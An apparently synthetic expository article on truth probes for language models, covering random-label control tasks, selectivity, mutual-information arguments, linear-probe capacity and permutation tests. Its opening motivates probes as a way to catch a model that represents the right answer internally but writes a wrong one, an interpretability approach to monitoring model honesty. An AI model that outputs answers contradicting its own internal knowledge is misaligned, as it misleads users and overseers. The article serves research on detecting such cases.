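# Control tasks, selectivity and probe capacity in tests for truth inside language models

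## What the accuracy of a truth probe can mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that tells true statements from false ones using the internal activity of a language model. Researchers run statements through the model, which stays frozen, and record some of the numbers it computes, called activations. They then train the classifier to predict the label "true" or "false" from those numbers. A reliable truth probe could reveal cases in which a model represents the right answer internally but writes a wrong one. Probes often score high. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% accuracy on test statements with activations from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Researchers disagree about how much of such a score comes from the language model and how much from the classifier.

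Probing comes from computational linguistics. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies that used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a neural network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a high score reflected the network's representation or only what the probe had learned by itself, and proposed a control with random labels. Most of the controls now in use came out of the dispute that followed. Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Li and colleagues introduced truth probes in 2022 and 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

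### From a sentence to a score

To process the statement "The city of Paris is in France.", a language model splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at the final full stop can carry information about everything before it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token.

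Researchers have to choose which activation to record. Marks and Tegmark (2023) made this choice by experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built a dataset on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Then they replaced single activations with those the model had computed for the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Replacements over the last word of the statement and its full stop had a marked effect, so they used the activation over the full stop at layer 15 for their probes.

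A linear probe turns this activation, written a, into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and w · a is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. The constant b is added to this sum, and the logistic function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a two-number activation a = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, w · a + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the probe classifies the statement as true. The activations for which w · a + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with "true" on one side and "false" on the other.

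Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training statements. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler method, mass-mean probing, which sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network) puts one or more hidden layers before the final sum. With one hidden layer the formula becomes

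p = σ(v · φ(Ua + c) + b)

where the matrix U and the constants c produce a new set of weighted sums, φ applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, such as setting negative values to zero, and v weighs the results. The boundary can now bend. The more hidden units such a probe has, the more different labellings of the same data it can fit, and this is what capacity means.

Researchers test a probe on labelled statements that they kept out of its training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%, or on the whole of a different dataset. Accuracy is the share of test statements that the probe classifies correctly. Many studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1.0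 is perfect. A probe can have a perfect AUROC but low accuracy. For example, if it gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.8, its AUROC is 1.0, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies every statement as true and gets half of a balanced test set wrong.

### Four explanations of a high score

Truth probes are interesting because their accuracy could mean that the model represents truth. On this account, by the layer being probed, the model has already computed whether the sentence about Paris fits what it learned in training, and the activation encodes the result. It is not obvious why a system trained to predict text would compute this, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible reason in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, a model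 that separates the two can better predict the rest of the text. Their toy model, a single-layer transformer (the standard architecture of language models), learned individual facts within a few training steps and developed a linear separation of true from false much later. They found a matching pattern in pretrained models.

A model may represent truth without using that representation when it writes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can read this information too.

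The probe may also work out the truth value itself. Suppose the activation records that the sentence names Paris, that it names France, and that Paris lies in France, but not whether the sentence is true. Those three facts are enough for a sufficiently flexible probe to work out the answer by comparing them. Barez and colleagues would then call truth computable from the representation rather than encoded in it.

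A probe's accuracy may also come from memorisation. A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, and when these outnumber the training statements, as they often do, it can fit practically any labelling of the training data, even a random one. Storing whole statements doesn't help a probe on held-out ones, but memorisation can still raise its score when parts of statements recur. If most of the training statements ending in "China" were true, a probe could attach "true" to that word and do well on new statements with the same ending. To guard against this, Marks and Tegmark drew the countries for their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. They also gave each city one true and one false statement, so a probe that had merely attached "true" to Paris would get the false Paris statement wrong.

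Truth also correlates with other properties, and the probe may be detecting one of those instead. The clearest candidate is how probable the text is. In the city dataset, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, so a probe that detected probable text would look like a good truth probe. Negation reverses this correlation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, and across the negated city statements the correlation is −0.63.

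To test whether truth probes might only be detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. These probes classified Spanish–English translations well, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Probability alone therefore does not explain truth probes that also succeed on negated statements. Those probes may still be detecting other properties that correlate with truth, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

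### Why accuracy alone is ambiguous

Belinkov illustrates the difficulty of interpreting probing results with a hypothetical score of 87.8, asking whether it is high or low, and compared with what. An alternative to counting correct answers is to measure mutual information, which is how much information about truth the activation contains. For truth, however, this value is known before anyone trains a probe.

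Write S for a statement drawn from a dataset and Y for its label. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits; for a dataset with as many true as false statements it is 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of the statement reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" has a fixed truth value, unlike "It is raining here", whose truth depends on who says it and when. The sentence S therefore determines the label Y, so H(Y | S) is zero and I(Y; S) equals H(Y), the full bit, which is the most information any representation can hold about the label.

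The activation A is a function of the sentence S. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot carry more information about the label Y than the sentence does, so I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; S). If no two sentences produce the same activation, one can in principle recover the sentence from the activation. The sentence is then also a function of the activation, and the same inequality gives I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; A). The two quantities are therefore equal, and the activation also holds the full bit.

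Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument about grammatical labels and Google's language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They concluded that BERT's word vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and that searching for syntax in them makes no sense if mutual information is the measure. They made the mild assumption that distinct sentences yield distinct vectors.

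Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a counterpart for decoder-only transformers such as Llama. Their proof treats the distance between the activations of two different prompts as a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a kind of smooth function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different activations, which rules out the first case. Ordinary gradient training then never moves the weights into that set.

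The theorem concerns exact real numbers and the activation over the last token, which is also the activation truth probes usually use. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) states it for every layer. Because computers round numbers, Nikolaou and colleagues also searched 100,000 prompts for collisions, meaning pairs whose activations are less than one millionth apart. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

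Early layers therefore hold the full bit about truth as much as late ones do. So does a network with random weights that has never processed a word about France, because the theorem covers untrained networks too. The activation also holds the full bit about any other label that the sentence fixes, such as whether the sentence has an even number of letters. If one tossed a coin for each statement and recorded the outcomes in a table as labels, the sentence would determine those labels too and the activation would hold the full bit about them, so mutual information cannot distinguish truth from the coin tosses.

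A more powerful probe doesn't help either. Pimentel and colleagues note that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any function if it has enough hidden units. If activations preserve the sentence, a probe with enough capacity and labelled data can therefore learn any function of the sentence from them, including its truth. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, gives a lower bound on mutual information, and better probes give tighter bounds. Pimentel and colleagues infer that one should always use the best probe available, and that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. This inference is sound if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But if activations preserve the sentence and the sentence determines its truth label, we already know that the mutual information equals the entropy of the labels.

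The condition "enough labelled data" matters, however, because a probe cannot learn where Quito is from any number of statements about Paris and Tokyo. If a probe trained on a few thousand statements judges new cities correctly, and no surface pattern gives the answers away, then the geographical knowledge must have come from the language model. This still doesn't show that the model computed whether each statement was true, since the probe may have compared the statement with the model's facts itself.

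What remains open is how easily truth can be extracted from the activation, and by what kind of probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a mathematical form. They fix a set V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes, and define

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

where H_V(Y | A) is the smallest average prediction error, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves with the activation, and H_V(Y) is the smallest it achieves without it. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. It contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the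 cipher gains nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

A language model may make information about truth more accessible without adding any, as decryption does for a message. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that the accuracy of truth probes peaks in the middle layers in all the models and datasets it covers. The amount of information about truth is the same at every layer, so the rise must reflect a change in how accessible it is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on the wording of city statements and their negations scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated Spanish–English translations. Published activation probes with the same training data had scored 0.96 and 0.99. The wording of each translation statement determines whether it is true, but a simple classifier cannot extract that information from the text.

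Ease of extraction is hard to measure. Pimentel and colleagues accept it as the better question, but warn that it involves more than the number of layers in a probe. Researchers use several measures: selectivity, which compares accuracy on real labels with accuracy on random ones; the number of labelled statements a probe needs; and description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

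## The random-label control task and the dispute over it

Selectivity comes from research on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Probes did this with about 97% accuracy on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well the same probes could learn arbitrary labels for words, to judge how much of that accuracy might come from memorisation.

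### One random tag for each word

The method distinguishes types from tokens. A type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "dog", and a token is a single occurrence of that word in a text. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences in which annotators have given each token one of 45 tags. For each type, they drew one tag at random, with probabilities matching the tags' frequencies in the real data, and gave that tag to every token of the type. If the draw gave "preposition" to "dog", every "dog" in the training and test sentences was tagged as a preposition.

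They trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same type, with the same settings and the same activations, on the random ones. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies on unseen sentences:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang require control tasks to have both structure and randomness. Structure means that the word type alone determines the tag. If each token were given its own random tag instead, nothing learned from the training sentences would carry over to the test sentences. Every probe would score at chance, and the scores could not be used to compare how well probes memorise. With one tag per type, a probe can learn the tag of "dog", but it has to recognise the word from activations that vary with context and map them all to the same tag.

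Each type's tag is drawn at random, independently of the others, so the tag of "dog" gives no clue to the tag of "cat" and the probe has to memorise both. If all animals shared a tag, the probe could exploit the similarity between the activations for "dog" and "cat", which the language model supplies.

A probe cannot memorise the tag of a word that is missing from its training data, so the ceiling on control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose types occur in training, plus the share guessed correctly from the rest. If 95% of test tokens had occurred in training and the probe guessed a fifth of the others correctly, the ceiling would be 96%.

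### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang obtained these accuracies, in per cent, with activations from the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP is more than 21 points ahead on the random ones. Its extra capacity mainly helped it memorise, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. The linear probe also memorised a great deal. Accuracy is measured per token, so a probe that has learned the tags of common words already gets many tokens right.

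With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP lost a tenth of a point on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, could also raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task, but only at some settings. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity in tagging, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real task than to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags.

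Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve the selectivity of MLP probes. It switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training, to reduce the gap between accuracy on training data and on test data. In the control task, however, memorisation also raises accuracy on the test data, because the same words recur there with the same tags. Stopping training early also had little effect on selectivity in tagging.

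Hewitt and Liang then looked at the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at separating adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect the MLPs separately detected signs of a plural and signs of a name, then combined them into a category that ELMo had not assigned to the word.

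Hewitt and Liang ran a second experiment on dependency edge prediction, in which the probe points from each word to the word it depends on grammatically, as "the" depends on "dog" in "the dog barked". Because the answer is a position in the sentence, the control used random rules instead of random tags. They randomly assigned each word type a rule to always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. An MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, a selectivity of −0.7. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so an MLP may be the better choice despite its low selectivity.

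Selectivity also reversed a ranking of ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes tagged words more accurately from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also had higher accuracy on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. An MLP showed the same reversal. The bilinear probe for dependency edge prediction did not, with a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

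The reversal in tagging comes entirely from the control task. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 6.0 points on random tags, from 71.2 to 65.2, but by only 0.6 on real tags. Hewitt and Liang propose that because the first layer is closer to ELMo's input word vectors, a probe can identify words more easily there and use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech. They offer this as an alternative to the view that the first layer represents parts of speech better, and leave open which layer does.

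### The lookup-table objection

Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information implies that one should always use the most accurate probe. They also object to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a task about sentences, so selectivity compares accuracies on two different kinds of problem.

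They also point out that the best solution to the control task needs no training. A lookup table returns the tag that a word had in the training data, and for a new word it returns the most frequent tag. If u is the share of test tokens whose types are new and e is the share of these that the guess gets wrong, the table's accuracy is

1 − u · e

With u = 0.05 and e = 0.8 this gives 0.96, the ceiling in the example above. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means preferring probes that are bad at storing facts about words. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason for this preference. They write that much of linguistic competence is generalisation, but that memorisation matters too, for example in learning words.

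Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that a probe could solve it only by memorising, so the existence of the lookup table is not a flaw. The dispute is about whether memorisation should count against a probe. It should if the aim is to find out what the language model contributes, because a probe that has memorised each word's tag got those tags from the annotators. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, it does not matter where the probe got the tags.

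Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the two examples that Hewitt and Liang gave in favour of selectivity. The MLPs mislabelled names ending in "s", but they made fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relied on the linear probe would misjudge ELMo more often. If layers differ under a linear probe but not under an MLP, the information may merely be easier to extract from one of them.

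They propose to keep the real labels and alter the input instead. A control function c replaces the activation A of each token with a vector that depends only on the word type, so that all information about context disappears. With Y for the tag, the gain is the additional information about the tag in the original activation:

gain = I(Y; A) − I(Y; c(A)) = H(Y | c(A)) − H(Y | A)

Each estimate comes from the best of 50 trained MLPs. In English the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe given an arbitrary code for each word left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the tag. A probe given fastText word vectors, which ignore context, left 0.39 bits, and one given BERT activations left 0.23. Word identity alone therefore removed more than four fifths of the uncertainty, and BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. A probe that memorises words can do the control task and most of the real task.

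The gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues studied. In the other six, including Turkish and Finnish, it was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because the activation determines the word and so has at least as much information about the tag as the word's fastText embedding. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from limited data. So although they intended to measure only how much information there is, their estimates also depend on how easily a probe can extract it.

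Control functions do not establish what a model represents either. With a perfect probe, the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to what the word alone provides. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this quantity is a property of the language and would be the same for any representation that preserves the sentence.

### Control accuracy on a random model

A different objection came from an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared two ordinary probes, an MLP and logistic regression, with a method that has no separate classifier. They appended the word in question to the sentence, put 200 trainable vectors in front of it, and let GPT-2 itself choose the tag as its next token. They ran all three methods on the trained model and on a copy with random weights, and obtained these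 accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Selectivity on trained model | Random model, real tags | Random model, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on random tags fell sharply for all three methods when the model had random weights. This would not have happened if accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The probe has to learn the random tags itself, but it can do so only if it can identify each word from the activations.

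Training can also make random tags harder for a probe to fit. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that their linear probe scored 75.7 on random tags with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, higher than on either trained layer of ELMo. Those word vectors were already trained, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2.

Prompting also ranks differently in the two comparisons. It is the least selective of the three methods, but on the real tags with the random model it did hardly better than always choosing the most frequent tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. The two ordinary probes rank the same way in both comparisons, since logistic regression was more selective than the MLP and also learned less from the random model. Comparing these two probes is slightly confounded, because logistic regression used only the last layer and the MLP used a weighted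 mixture of layers. Prompting differs from both because its trainable vectors change how GPT-2 processes the sentence, so GPT-2's activations are no longer the ones that the probes receive.

### Whether the two controls are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile control tasks with control functions. They began with the claim by Pimentel and colleagues that "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" are a false dichotomy. A probe's cross-entropy, its average prediction error in bits, splits into three terms:

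cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. The entropy H(Y) depends only on the labels. A low error can therefore come from high mutual information or from a probe that matches the true probabilities closely. Zhu and Rudzicz identify these with the two possible answers to Hewitt and Liang's question.

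The formula separates two quantities, but it does not show how much of a probe's performance is due to the model and how much to the probe. If the activations preserve the sentence, the mutual information is the same at every layer, so any difference in error between layers must come from the KL term. That term depends on both how the activations arrange the information and what the probe can learn. For truth labels, the activation holds the full bit, so the first two terms cancel and the probe's whole error is the KL term.

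Zhu and Rudzicz then measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, as the error on the control task minus the error on the real one:

difference = I(Y; A) + KL(control) − KL(real) + constant

The estimate of the gain with a control function has the same form. They derive from this that, if the randomisation is ideal, the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

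The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are not, because the word determines the tag and one can identify the word from the activation. If the tags were independent, no probe could predict them better than chance, and the MLP would not have reached 92.8%. One cannot drop KL(control) as irrelevant in their task, because it shows how well the probe has memorised the tags, which selectivity is meant to capture.

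The experimental evidence for equivalence is also thin. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT by selectivity and by gain, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because it is on a par with the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy for a single control, but that was also low, between 0.06 and 0.18. Belinkov later called the two criteria "almost equivalent", which these results don't support. The criteria do lead to some of the same broad advice, such as using a small amount of weight decay. MLPs with 40 to 80 hidden units also ranked above probes with no hidden layer on both criteria, so the simplest probe is not always the most selective.

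### A comparison without a fixed scale

Researchers still use selectivity on newer models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, up to Llama-3.1-8B, to predict a word's inflection, such as past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes were on average more selective than MLPs, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. Selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero at all depths, although linear probes predicted the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of English models.

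Li and Subramani take the near-zero value to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe that recognises the form can learn the real label and the random one in much the same way. When word identity almost determines the real property, selectivity will be low even if the information is easy to extract.

Selectivity can also be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through 19 stages of training. Two of their tasks concerned grammatical structure, namely a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the tree of such dependencies. Selectivity for both was below zero at every stage. A linear probe could easily identify the word and hence its random label,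 whereas the real labels depended more on context. A representation cannot hold a negative amount of information about sentence structure, so zero selectivity does not show that a property is absent. Selectivity on both tasks still rose during training, as expected if the models were making the structure easier to decode.

In the same experiments, some tasks had the probe predict how frequent a word or a sequence of words is. Wang and colleagues scored these by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. No word or sequence in the test data had occurred in training, so the probe could not have learned the control task's random values for them, and its control score was negative. Subtracting this negative score raised selectivity above the score on the real task, and in some tasks above 1. How researchers split their data can therefore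 change selectivity even when the model and the probe stay the same.

High selectivity shows only that a probe does much better on the real labels than on one kind of arbitrary label. The probe may still have computed the property from other information in the activation, or detected a property that correlates with it. The cases above count against the still common reading, stated by Barez and colleagues, that high selectivity shows that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

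Selectivity remains useful for comparing probes on the same activations, with the same data and the same control. The probes then have equal access to word identity, so any difference in control accuracy comes from the probes themselves. If two probes do equally well on the real task, as Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and MLP did, the more selective one is less likely to have succeeded by memorising. When comparing layers or models, a difference in selectivity can come from accuracy on either the real task or the control, so researchers need to report both.

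Selectivity alone is not enough to choose between two probes when the more selective one is less accurate. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and other colleagues later proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together for a range of probes. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form the frontier. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead measured description length, which they say does not require tuning probes for selectivity.

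Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Truth is such a property. In tagging, a control task attaches each random label to a word that recurs in hundreds of sentences, but a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" usually occurs once in a dataset. A control for truth therefore has to attach its random labels to a part of the statement that recurs in other statements, such as the name of the city.

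## Random labels for true and false statements

A linear probe with more weights than training statements can fit almost any labels, so only its score on statements outside the training set can count as evidence. A random-label control may add to that evidence, depending on which statements share a random label and how researchers split the statements into training and test sets.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

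With two labels, p points have 2^p possible labellings. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of these a hyperplane through the origin can reproduce, with all the "true" points on one side and all the "false" points on the other. For points in n dimensions, *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the number as

N(n, p) = 2 · Σ (p − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

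where (p − 1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of p − 1. The points must be in general position. By the definition in *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), this means that in any group of up to n points, no point is a weighted sum of the others.

The proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Suppose a hyperplane reproduces some labelling of p points, and a new point arrives. If a hyperplane that fits the labelling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can only fall on one side. A hyperplane that has to pass through a given point loses one dimension of freedom, so N(n − 1, p) of the labellings split in two:

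N(n, p + 1) = N(n, p) + N(n − 1, p)

In a plane, for example, three points have eight labellings, and lines through the origin can reproduce 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 of them. The constant b in a linear probe lets the boundary miss the origin. This has the same effect as adding a dimension, so the count rises to N(3, 3) = 8. Four points have 16 labellings, and a probe with a constant can reproduce N(3, 4) = 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot reproduce give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that a probe with a constant can never reproduce more than N(n + 1, p) labellings, wherever the points lie.

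When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum covers every possible k and N(n, p) equals 2^p, the number of possible labellings. The activations of LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 dimensions, and Marks and Tegmark's dataset of city statements joined in pairs with "and" has 1,500 statements. If the activations for these statements are in general position, a linear probe can fit all 2^1500 labellings. Perfect training accuracy is then no evidence about truth, because the probe could have achieved it with any labels.

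The share of labellings that a probe can fit falls to one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which here means 10,240 statements. Marks and Tegmark also adapted a collection of 31,960 factual claims. A linear probe could fit practically none of the random labellings of that set, so perfect training accuracy on it would be evidence of more than the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels.

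Activations may not be in general position. Suppose each activation were exactly the sum of a vector for the city and a vector for the country. Then the activations for Paris–Italy and Lyon–Canada would have the same sum as those for Paris–Canada and Lyon–Italy, so no linear probe could score the first two above its threshold and the last two below it. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that outside general position there are fewer separable labellings and that they are harder to count exactly.

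If the activations lie in a lower-dimensional subspace and are in general position there, Cover's formula still holds with the subspace's dimension. For p statements in n dimensions, the share of labellings that a probe without a constant can fit equals the chance that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than n heads. For 1,500 statements, this share is almost 100% in 1,000 dimensions, one half in 750 and about 0.5% in 700. Small departures from a subspace are enough to restore general position in the full space, but a probe needs large weights to exploit them, and researchers usually penalise large weights. Cover's theorem counts the labellings that some hyperplane fits, but a particular training method may not find that hyperplane.

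### Which statements share a label

Random labels can vary from statement to statement, or all statements about the same entity or with the same template can share one. This table shows an invented draw of each kind for six statements:

| Statement | Truth | Shuffled | By city | By template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | false | true | false |
| The city of Paris is in Canada. | false | false | true | false |
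| The city of Paris is not in Canada. | true | true | true | true |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | false | false | false |
| The city of Tokyo is in Poland. | false | true | false | false |
| The city of Tokyo is not in Japan. | false | true | false | true |

The shuffled-label control permutes the real labels across individual statements. The entity-level control assigns a label to each city by coin toss, and the template-level control does the same for each sentence form. In both of these controls, a probe can apply what it learns in training to new statements, because the city or the sentence form recurs. Hewitt and Liang's tagging control has the same structure, with words in place of cities.

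Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as random labels on inputs and omit the condition that inputs of the same type share a label. If each statement occurs only once, following their description produces a shuffled-label control.

### Shuffled labels and permutation tests

A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that carries over to held-out statements, just as with a separate random tag for each token. Its expected accuracy on balanced data is therefore 50% whatever its capacity, and selectivity is accuracy on the true labels minus 50 percentage points.

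Shuffled labels can reveal errors in the procedure. If researchers let the test labels influence training, or choose the layer with the best test score, the score with shuffled labels tends to rise above chance too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes for correctness in medical question answering, on four models and four styles of writing. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached up to 0.622. With real labels, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77. The highest of many chance scores is usually above 0.5, so researchers should compare the best layer with real labels to the best layer with shuffled ones.

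Shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and every property of the text, not just correctness. If longer questions had more correct answers, a probe that detected only length would do well on the real labels and fall to chance on the shuffled ones. The shuffled-label control therefore can't establish the study's conclusion that its probes detect correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states".

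*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a task with three classes. Probes on 13 models scored between 69% and 91% with real labels but averaged 33.2%, about chance, with shuffled ones. The study infers that the classifier was not just separating arbitrary classes. However, the chance score shows only that arbitrary labels do not carry over to new examples. A probe may still be able to separate arbitrary classes perfectly in training.

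Shuffling labels can also fail to expose near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets. Suppose the training set contains "The city of Paris is in France." and the test set contains "Paris, the city, is in France." A probe that has memorised the first statement may also label the second correctly, which raises its accuracy on the real task. After shuffling, the two statements have the same label only about half the time, so memorising the first no longer helps and the control doesn't reveal the problem.

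Many shuffles together make a permutation test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. The researcher shuffles the labels B times and repeats the whole procedure each time. If T is the real score, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (1 + B)

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training. Each time it shuffles the labels, it takes the maximum score over layers. This corrects for the advantage of choosing the best layer for the real labels, because the best layer is also chosen for each set of shuffled labels.

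The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, it is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports this value for each of five models' representations, although their scores differed, so the p-values cannot be used to rank the representations.

A score well above 0.5 can fail the test if the dataset is small. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a probe for distinguishing two forms of dementia from recordings of brain activity, using one vector of 38,912 numbers per participant. The probe scored 0.670. With shuffled labels, the average score was 0.517 and the standard deviation was 0.106. The p-value was 0.099.

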